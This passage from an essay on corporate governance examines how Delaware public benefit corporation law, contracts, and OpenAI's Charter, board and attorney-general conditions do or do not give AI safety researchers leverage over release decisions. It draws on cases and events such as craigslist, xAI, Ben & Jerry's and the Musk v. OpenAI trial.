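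Legal protection also cannot give staff expertise. The panel judged that Boeing's unit had enough staff for the time being but was losing experience as older employees left or retired during the pandemic. The FAA had similar trouble keeping the people who oversaw the unit. Even without pressure, an inexperienced inspector may sign off a defective aircraft because they do not recognise the defect.

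## What a public benefit purpose obliges a Delaware company to do

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs), the form that OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted, requires directors to balance profit against a public benefit and lets some stockholders sue over that duty. It does not mention employees, unlike the laws that protect Boeing's inspectors and Europe's data protection officers, which were written for those particular jobs.

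### What craigslist's directors risked

Directors of an ordinary company can get into trouble when they put a mission first, which helps explain why a special form exists. Craigslist, the classified advertising website, was an ordinary for-profit Delaware company with about 34 employees. It charged only for job postings in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, ran it largely as a community service. In 2004 the auction company eBay bought out the only other stockholder, paying $32 million for a 28.4 percent stake. Newmark and Buckmaster received $16 million of that money.

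In June 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States, as its agreement with the two men allowed. According to *Corporate Purposes in a Free Enterprise System*, a law journal comment on the case, eBay had used its seat on craigslist's board to obtain confidential data for the project. Newmark and Buckmaster responded on January 1, 2008, with three measures:

- a rights plan, or "poison pill", that kept eBay from buying more shares and from selling its whole stake as one block
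- staggered board elections, so that eBay could no longer elect a director by itself
- an offer of new shares to any stockholder who gave craigslist first refusal on its existing ones, which the two men accepted and eBay declined, so that eBay's stake fell to 24.9 percent

eBay sued, and Chancellor Chandler ruled in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (2010) that the rights plan and the share offer breached the directors' duties to eBay. The directors had argued that the rights plan would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when eBay might buy control from their heirs. Chandler admired their wish to serve communities but held that a for-profit company with outside investors was the wrong vehicle for purely philanthropic ends. Its directors must promote its value for the stockholders, and "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to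 mean at least that."

The ruling is narrower than that sentence suggests. Chandler also wrote that courts ordinarily will not question a rational judgment that charity, higher pay or a particular culture eventually benefits stockholders. He reviewed the rights plan more strictly because it was a defensive measure. The directors made no serious attempt to show that not charging users made craigslist more profitable, and he found that they had adopted the plan to punish eBay. He cancelled two of the three measures but left the staggered board in place and did not make craigslist charge for anything.

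The directors of an ordinary AI company could therefore delay a model's release if they believed that a disaster would ruin the business. They would face more legal risk if they admitted that the delay would cost stockholders money with no later return, particularly if they said so while resisting a takeover.

### The stated benefit and the duty to balance

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a company's certificate of incorporation to identify it as a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. It can be artistic, religious, scientific or almost any other kind. The company chooses the wording, and the statute does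 not set out how specific it must be.

Section 365 requires directors to manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. It does not specify how much weight each should receive. If the researcher's company is deciding whether to release a model, the board must consider investors' returns, the people the model might harm, and the mission, but it can lawfully decide that returns matter most in that decision.

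The rest of section 365 protects the directors. They owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by what the company does. Someone harmed by the model might have a claim under other laws, but could not sue the directors for neglecting the mission. Directors also satisfy their duties to stockholders and the company if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test very few real decisions would fail.

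Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest, so a director with a large shareholding can still count as disinterested when voting on a release that would raise the share price. Directors are also unlikely to have to pay money damages. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not been disloyal or acted in bad faith, unless the certificate provides otherwise.

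Companies can commit to more than the statute requires. OpenAI adopted a stricter clause on safety, and Anthropic gave a trust the power to elect some of its directors.

### The statement every two years

Section 366 comes closest of the statute's provisions to forcing the company to act. At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

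Unlike an environmental impact statement, a PBC's statement can come two years after a decision and need only go to stockholders. The certificate or bylaws may require the company to publish it or to use an outside standard. The board also chooses how to measure progress. If it uses the number of people who use the company's products, a model that half the safety team opposed could appear in the statement as a success.

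The statement may still be useful to safety staff. When a board adopts an objective such as "complete dangerous-capability testing before every release", it turns a broad mission into something a researcher can check. If a manager proposes to skip the tests, the researcher can point out that the company will have to report to its investors on that objective.

### Who may sue, and how many shares it takes

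Neither employees nor the public can enforce the public benefit purpose. Under Section 367, only stockholders who own enough of the company can sue over the balancing duty, and the section does not assign any regulator to bring such suits.

In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, they must together own at least 2 percent or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million minimum therefore applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million. Stockholders who sue on behalf of a traditional corporation face no minimum holding, according to a casebook on the open platform H2O. In 2017, the heading of section 367 was "Derivative suits", meaning suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf. The current text covers suits of any type, so stockholders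 cannot avoid the minimum by suing in their own names.

OpenAI was worth $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). Stockholders would need to own 2% of the company, or about $17 billion of stock, to sue. A thousand employees suing together would each need $17 million of stock, so in practice only very large investors could sue. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing that June. A listing would lower the requirement to $2 million without changing the company's purpose.

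Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, and ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Two percent of the company would be $35 billion, but stockholders now need only $2 million of stock to sue, or one part in 875,000 of the company at that valuation. That is about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83, reported in Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). Twenty employees with $100,000 of stock each would have enough. They would have to keep it until they filed suit, and they might be tempted to sell sooner, since staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

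If the researcher and nineteen colleagues at a listed PBC owned that much stock, and the board approved a model despite the safety team's written warning, the group could first use its stockholder right to inspect certain company records. Those records might show whether the directors ever saw the warning, which matters because the statute protects only informed decisions. The group would have a serious argument if management kept the warning from the board, but would probably lose if the directors read it, discussed it for an hour and approved the release anyway.

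The employees' stock options and unvested awards probably would not count towards the $2 million, because the statute refers to outstanding shares that the plaintiffs own. If they sued on the company's behalf, they would generally need to have owned stock when the board made its decision, so a recent recruit might not qualify. They could not ask a judge to rank safety above revenue, because the statute requires directors only to balance competing interests. The PBC law does not protect them from retaliation, and twenty employees suing the directors would be easy to identify.

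Even if the plaintiffs won, it is unclear what remedy they would get, because the PBC provisions do not list any. A judge might tell the board to reconsider in light of the warning, much as courts send an inadequate impact statement back to an agency, but by then the model might have been on sale for a year.

### The first ruling on PBC directors

Nobody appears to have obtained a ruling in a suit to make directors pursue a public benefit. For thirteen years, the Delaware courts said almost nothing about PBC directors' duties. Glover and Korn (2026) observed that the statute had produced almost no case law on what directors owe stockholders when they sell control. On July 29, 2026, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, but the plaintiffs had sued over money.

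MPower Financing, a student lender organised as a public benefit corporation, needed capital, and a committee of its independent directors negotiated a deal with two existing investors. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the deal gave the investors convertible debt, and that converting it into stock would raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other current and former stockholders sued, arguing mainly that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

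Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for its stockholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this cannot be the only aim at a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance all three sets of interests. He dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had challenged only the financial side of the decision, not the balance as a whole, and so had not overcome the statute's protection for informed, disinterested directors. He also interpreted the "ordinary, sound judgment" test as ruling out only corporate waste, which in Delaware law means something close to giving the company's assets away.

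The law firm Akerman notes that the court repeatedly faulted the plaintiffs for not obtaining the company's records before they sued. The firm advises boards to record in their minutes how they weighed stockholders, other affected people and the mission. If companies follow that advice, the statute may gain a little of the indirect influence that the National Environmental Policy Act had on project managers. A director who has to approve minutes describing how the board considered the public might ask to see the safety team's report first. The incentive is much weaker, though, because agencies expected angling clubs and environmental groups to sue them, while few PBC directors have much reason to expect a lawsuit over the mission.

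### How xAI dropped its benefit status

How long a purpose lasts also depends on how easily the company can remove it. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of Delaware's public benefit corporation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that xAI's stated aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", and that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report. On paper, these duties were stricter than Delaware's, which require only a statement to stockholders every two years.

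xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024, according to state records that CNBC reported on in 2025 and that MediaPost described in *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The company made no announcement. A year later Musk's own lawyer was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI, and the company had reportedly never published an impact report. An xAI employee who cited the purpose in late 2024 would have been relying on a provision that no longer existed.

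Delaware has made it easier for a public benefit corporation (PBC) to drop its benefit purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on the votes needed for certain amendments and mergers, and dropping the purpose then required the support of two-thirds of the voting stock. Lawmakers removed that requirement in 2020, and section 363 now covers only mergers involving nonprofits. A PBC can generally delete its purpose as it would most other parts of its certificate, with a board resolution and a majority of the voting stock, unless the certificate requires more. A listed company would have to hold that vote in public, but staff at a private company with a controlling owner might first learn of the change from press reports.

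### The contract that protected Ben & Jerry's mission

A contract term is harder to delete because the other party has to agree. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. Unlike the staff of a public benefit corporation, the board could sue Unilever if it thought the company had broken the agreement.

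Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board clashed in 2021 over the board's wish to stop sales in the West Bank. Unilever sold the brand's rights in Israel the next year over the board's objections, and the resulting lawsuit ended in a settlement. In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and blocking its statements on Gaza. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which inherited the dispute.

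Magnum introduced retroactive term limits and a new code of conduct. Six of the board's eight members left in 2026, including its chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). The former directors say Magnum wrongfully removed them. In August a federal judge dismissed large parts of their case, including the claim that Magnum had tried to censor the brand's political positions. Magnum has filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of abusive behaviour and of steering foundation money to a nonprofit she founded. Her lawyers call the accusations a campaign of intimidation over her support for Palestinian rights.

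The judge let several claims about corporate control and financial obligations continue, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. Cofounder Ben Cohen said the company had added them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have experience in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech. They do not seem opposed to the mission, but having just seen six predecessors leave, they may be slower to challenge the parent company.

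Money was another source of pressure. In July the brand's charitable foundation said that Magnum had cut its funding and put its operations at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). By December the foundation was planning to close by the end of the year, and it and the independent board were suing Magnum (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). Magnum calls the foundation's account a "mischaracterization". The brand's chief executive, Jochanan Senf, says the brand can still pursue its social mission while making good ice cream and a profit, and points to refugee support in Britain. Sales grew by 9 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

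The contract has done more for the mission than benefit status did for xAI's. Relations between the parent and the board broke down only after two decades, and the board has since won one settlement, while part of its second case is still pending. A court may still find that Magnum broke the agreement, but by then the new directors could have been in charge of the mission for a year or more, and the old foundation will probably be gone. Similarly, a lawsuit may have saved the legal existence of the offices that Congress created at Homeland Security, but it did not bring back their staff.

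### Permission to put the mission first

Many lawyers who advise PBCs would say that the form is meant to free directors from the problem that Newmark and Buckmaster had, and that it is a mistake to judge it by how well outsiders can enforce it. Simmerman and colleagues conclude from the MPower ruling that a board acting on an informed, disinterested and rational basis should have "significant protection and flexibility". On this view, the statute permits a board to turn down profit for its mission and leaves that decision to the people who run the company.

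There is a good practical reason to stop there. If everyone affected by an AI model could sue over the mission, a patient waiting for a new drug could challenge a release as too late while someone worried about misuse challenged it as too early. A judge would have no better standard for choosing between these claims than for deciding whether an agency has been a good trustee of the environment.

Anthropic gave a small example of the freedom the defenders have in mind. Brady also reported that, within two weeks of its listing, the company said it would wait at least six weeks before training its next model so that it could first strengthen its security and safeguards. A stockholder who wanted the model sooner would have almost no chance of overturning that decision, but an ordinary company could probably have defended a six-week delay too, as sensible management. The PBC form would matter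 more if the delay lasted two years, or if the board rejected a high bid from a buyer who planned to close the safety team.

The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) puts the duty more strongly, writing that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests. The statute uses the word "shall", so balancing them is a legal duty. But only investors can enforce it, and most who sue will probably do so because they have lost money. The protection also covers directors who favour revenue as fully as cautious ones, and in its first test in court it shielded a financing deal.

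The public benefit purpose helps the researcher most when an executive insists that the company cannot wait because it has a legal duty to maximise profit. That is wrong at a PBC, and the researcher can cite section 365 to prove it. The statute is of little help against an executive who accepts that the company may wait but would rather release the model now.

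## OpenAI's charter from 2018 to the Musk trial

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation only in October 2025. Before that, a nonprofit board controlled the whole company and did not have to maximise anyone's profit. On paper, this looked like stronger backing for safety staff than a duty to balance interests.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on the board's members. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay from February 2023, OpenAI explained the cap as a way to weaken its incentive to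 release something catastrophically dangerous.

In principle, a researcher who believed that a release would betray the mission could therefore appeal to directors who had no shares in the company and could dismiss the chief executive.

### What the Charter promises

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, a year before it took on investors. In it, OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also commits to do the research needed to make AGI safe, to avoid uses that harm humanity or concentrate power too much, and to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

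OpenAI feared that a race in the last stages of AGI development would not leave time for safety precautions. In the charter's most unusual promise, it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

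A researcher who wanted to invoke this promise would first have to convince OpenAI's executives that a rival was ahead, had good values, and took safety seriously. Executives seldom believe all of that about a competitor. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and no rival has a right to demand one. Still, the promise is much more specific than the mission, and a researcher could at least ask what odds the executives gave each competitor.

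Executives can quote the Charter too. The Charter states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

Euronews (2026) pointed out that the principles Altman published in April 2026 omit the promise to step aside. The old Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so an employee could argue that the promise remained in force, but would have trouble finding anyone with the authority to decide.

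### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board dismissed Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023. It had six members: Altman; Brockman, its chair; Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the outsiders voted Altman out and removed Brockman as chair. Their legal power to do so was fairly clear, since they were a majority of a board that chose its own members. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI but had no board seat.

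In its announcement, the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work. It added that OpenAI was structured to advance its mission, but gave no example of a false statement or a dangerous decision. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive two days later, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

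Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors. In it he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other, drawing much of the material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. These complaints are compatible with Shear's statement, because a board can't oversee safety if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it about safety, even if it isn't worried about any particular product.

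On November 20, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees. Sutskever also signed the letter.

The employees also invoked the mission, writing that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They reported that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That reading had some basis in the Charter, where OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. The mission could therefore, in theory, outlive the company. But this argument was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs depended on OpenAI. Many also had money at stake, because the company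 was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Others were loyal to Altman or could not see why the board had acted, and the letter does not show how many signed for which reason.

The board gave in late on November 21 and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined.

Murati's testimony at the 2026 trial suggests how much the fear of collapse mattered. In a video deposition shown on May 6, she said that Altman had created chaos and deceived senior colleagues. But she also said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" during the turmoil and that she had wanted him to stay on as chief executive. This account comes from AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, which gets the year of Musk's first lawsuit wrong and may have other errors. If it is right, Murati,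 a main source of the complaints against Altman, did not want the board to remove him.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, and that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. He also described talks that weekend about a merger with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. He opposed the idea, and the talks soon failed. Merging with a rival known for its concern with safety would have resembled what the Charter promised, though nobody involved is known to have cited that clause.

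After Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 the company published a summary of the findings. According to the summary, the previous board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board had good reason to want the matter closed, but the finding about haste matches Sutskever's testimony.

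The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. Most of an AI company's value depends on people who can find another job within days. About nine-tenths of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for another company within the week, a threat the Army Corps of Engineers has never faced. The directors might have kept more of the staff if they had published even part of Sutskever's memo, although that would have exposed the colleagues who had confided in him.

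### The promise of 20 percent

On July 5, 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem. Research of this kind involves training and testing large models, so even excellent researchers can do little without enough chips.

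The announcement did not specify a yearly schedule or a share of OpenAI's future computing power. Suppose the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units. The team was due 20 of them over four years. OpenAI could supply five units a year, or two in the first year and most of the rest in the fourth, and either schedule would fit the announcement. If the company's total use meanwhile grew to 300 units a year, a team receiving five would have less than 2 percent of it.

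In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never come close to 20 percent. His anonymous sources said that leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips and had never made clear how they would calculate the share. Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, which lends the account some support, though people who have just left a company may have grievances.

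Leike resigned in the middle of that month, within a day or so of Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that he had disagreed for some time with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

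Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI described disbanding the team as a way to integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research. That August, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

This promise was broader than the one in 2023, which was for research on controlling superhuman AI. Safety efforts across a whole company could also include blocking harmful requests to ChatGPT. OpenAI may have met the broader target, but it does not appear to have published figures that would let an outsider check.

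Leike was about as well placed to object as a safety researcher can be. He helped run the team, his co-leader was a founder of the company, and the promise of chips was public and included a figure. But nobody outside management could order OpenAI to provide them. European law, by contrast, requires a company to give its data protection officer the resources the job needs. Leike could cite only an announcement, which was open to interpretation by the same people who allocated the chips.

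### The former employees' brief

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and have the nonprofit give up control in return for a large shareholding. Musk was already suing the company. On April 11, 2025, twelve former employees asked the judge in that case for permission to file an amicus brief, which lets people who are not parties to a lawsuit offer the court information or arguments.

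The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. The Decoder reported that they included research and policy leads, and that they described the nonprofit's control as a critical condition of their involvement. They wrote that people recruiting for OpenAI commonly cited its governance as a reason to choose it over competitors such as Google. Colleagues used the same argument to persuade employees, including some of the twelve, to stay. According to the brief, Altman called the nonprofit's oversight "paramount" for putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term profit at a staff meeting in 2020. The former employees also warned that a company free of that oversight would have little reason to keep the promise to assist a safer rival.

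One of them was harsher about Altman personally. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quoted that person calling him a "person of low integrity" and accusing him of lying to staff about how much he knew of agreements that barred departing employees from ever criticising the company. Altman had said in 2024 that he was embarrassed by a provision in the exit documents under which people could have lost their vested shares, and that he had not known about it. OpenAI withdrew the provision.

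The brief is good evidence that the Charter affected where some people chose to work, since these twelve critics said it had affected their own choices. They are a small, self-selected group and were recalling their motives after falling out with the company, but OpenAI would hardly have kept mentioning its governance to candidates if none of them cared. The arrangement suited the company well, because employees who join for a mission have much less basis for suing if it is abandoned than they usually would over a promised bonus that was never paid.

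OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same. It said the new structure would match those of Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked, and xAI, which had already dropped its benefit corporation status.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief in an order that May, writing that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues". She was deciding whether Musk's claims were legally sound enough to continue, and judges generally assume at that stage that the plaintiff's facts are true. Her refusal was therefore not a judgment on the former employees' honesty.

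A few days later OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The twelve former employees had wanted this result, and their brief may have added to the public pressure, but they lacked the attorneys general's legal powers over the nonprofit.

### Musk's charitable trust claim

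Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and sued again in federal court on August 5, 2024. By the trial in April 2026, only two of his many claims remained for the jury: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026).

A charitable trust can arise when a donor gives money for a stated charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. The recipient must then use the money for that purpose. Attorneys general normally enforce such trusts, though a donor can sometimes sue too. California's attorney general had declined to join Musk's lawsuit. An employee who had worked at OpenAI for six years but donated no money would probably have had no such claim.

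Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and turned the charity into a business worth more than $800 billion. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. Molo also pressed Brockman about an old journal entry that described starting a for-profit without Musk as "morally bankrupt", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

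OpenAI denied that it had promised to remain a nonprofit forever. It said Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control of the company, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to merge it into Tesla. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that his donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. They pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was now worth roughly $200 billion (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), which made the nonprofit one of the best-funded in the world.

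The Charter was a less natural basis for Musk's claim than the public argument about the case might suggest. By OpenAI's account, his direct donations stopped in 2017, the year before the company published the Charter. He could hardly have relied on it when he gave the money, although a court might have accepted it as evidence of what the founders had meant all along.

The trial was also poorly suited to deciding whether OpenAI had neglected safety. When Molo asked what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could testify about, the judge ruled that the danger of AI destroying humanity was outside the scope of the case. Jurors heard hours of testimony about Altman's 2023 dismissal, but Musk's lawyers used it mainly to attack Altman's credibility. Molo said in closing that the defendants could not win if jurors did not trust Altman. OpenAI's lawyer answered that other witnesses and the documents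 supported Altman, while nothing corroborated Musk (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

### A verdict about timing

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed the federal case on August 5, 2024, so the claim was too late if it had arisen before August 5, 2021, and he knew or should have known about it before then. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limits on profits.

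OpenAI (2025) had asked the judge for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. She declined to decide the case on the basis of the deadline because the two sides disputed the facts, and left the question to a jury of nine. The jury was only advisory, so the judge could reach a different conclusion.

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They reached the same conclusion about his claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict that day and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

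Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached its mission. The jury answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published. No court has ruled on whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether the move towards profit was consistent with the founders' promises. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, nevertheless called the verdict a substantive decision and said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". Musk called it "a calendar technicality" and insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

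Savitt argued that Musk had kept the claims in reserve to use against a competitor he could not beat in the market. Time limits discourage that tactic, but they also make it harder to enforce a mission that a company abandons gradually. Anyone who sues after the first small change will be told that nothing has been breached yet, but if they wait for an obvious breach, they may be told that the time limit began running years ago. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, concludes that private individuals are unreliable enforcers of a nonprofit's obligations. Musk was an especially awkward one because he owned a rival company and had once wanted to run OpenAI himself.

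Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which does not appear to have ruled yet. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the judge herself suggested that an appeal would be difficult. A win would probably lead to further proceedings on the charitable trust claim, not an immediate ruling that OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The trial had not covered Musk's antitrust claims, which might lead to a second phase. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought that three weeks of testimony about fierce competition in AI would not make those claims any easier to prove.

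## OpenAI's safety committee under the attorneys general's conditions

Musk's lawsuit failed because he brought it too late. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had much firmer authority than Musk to hold the company to its mission. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose its restructuring into a public benefit corporation if it met certain conditions. One of these secured the power of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, to stop the release of a model.

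### Why a state can question a charity's directors

A charity has no stockholders to sue directors who misuse its money, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too loosely defined to sue, so American states give that job to the attorney general. In California, a statute on charitable trusts makes the attorney general primarily responsible for ensuring that charities follow their founding documents and for protecting their assets. The statute also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which sets out the department's conditions for OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of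 OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Either attorney general could have delayed OpenAI's restructuring by objecting to it, which gave both of them leverage. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, then spent months negotiating over the revised plan.

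An attorney general may have interests besides the charity's purpose. According to California's memorandum, OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit, and the company's first commitment in the document is to keep its headquarters there. Bonta listed that commitment beside safety and the protection of charitable assets in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A state that wants a company to stay has some reason to be lenient with it, although Bonta sued OpenAI a year later.

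### What the conditions require

Under OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, directors may now consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. This stricter rule replaces the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests.

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI warns that a new model could help criminals shut down hospitals, and that a fix would take three months and cost $2 billion in lost sales. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the danger and release the model. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation forbids its directors to consider the lost sales, and the researcher can cite that rule if an executive argues that investors will be furious.

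Revenue pays for research, so the executive could still cite the Charter's argument for staying at the cutting edge and describe a three-month delay as a setback for the mission. The directors may consider that argument, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a director who talked about the mission was really thinking about the share price. The rule probably most affects what people write down, since weighing lost sales against a safety risk in a board paper would create evidence of a breach.

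The exact wording of the mission also matters more under this rule. Jennings's office describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the first year under the conditions, complains that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from the mission during the restructuring. A researcher who can cite only the shorter wording must first argue that an unsafe model would not benefit humanity. Most people would accept that in general, but they might well dispute it for a particular model.

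The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety and security in OpenAI's development and deployment of models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and cannot sit on the company's, but may attend all of the company's board meetings.

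The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release because it thinks the release is a bad idea. This is a stronger power than anything in the National Environmental Policy Act, under which courts can fault an agency's assessment but not its choice.

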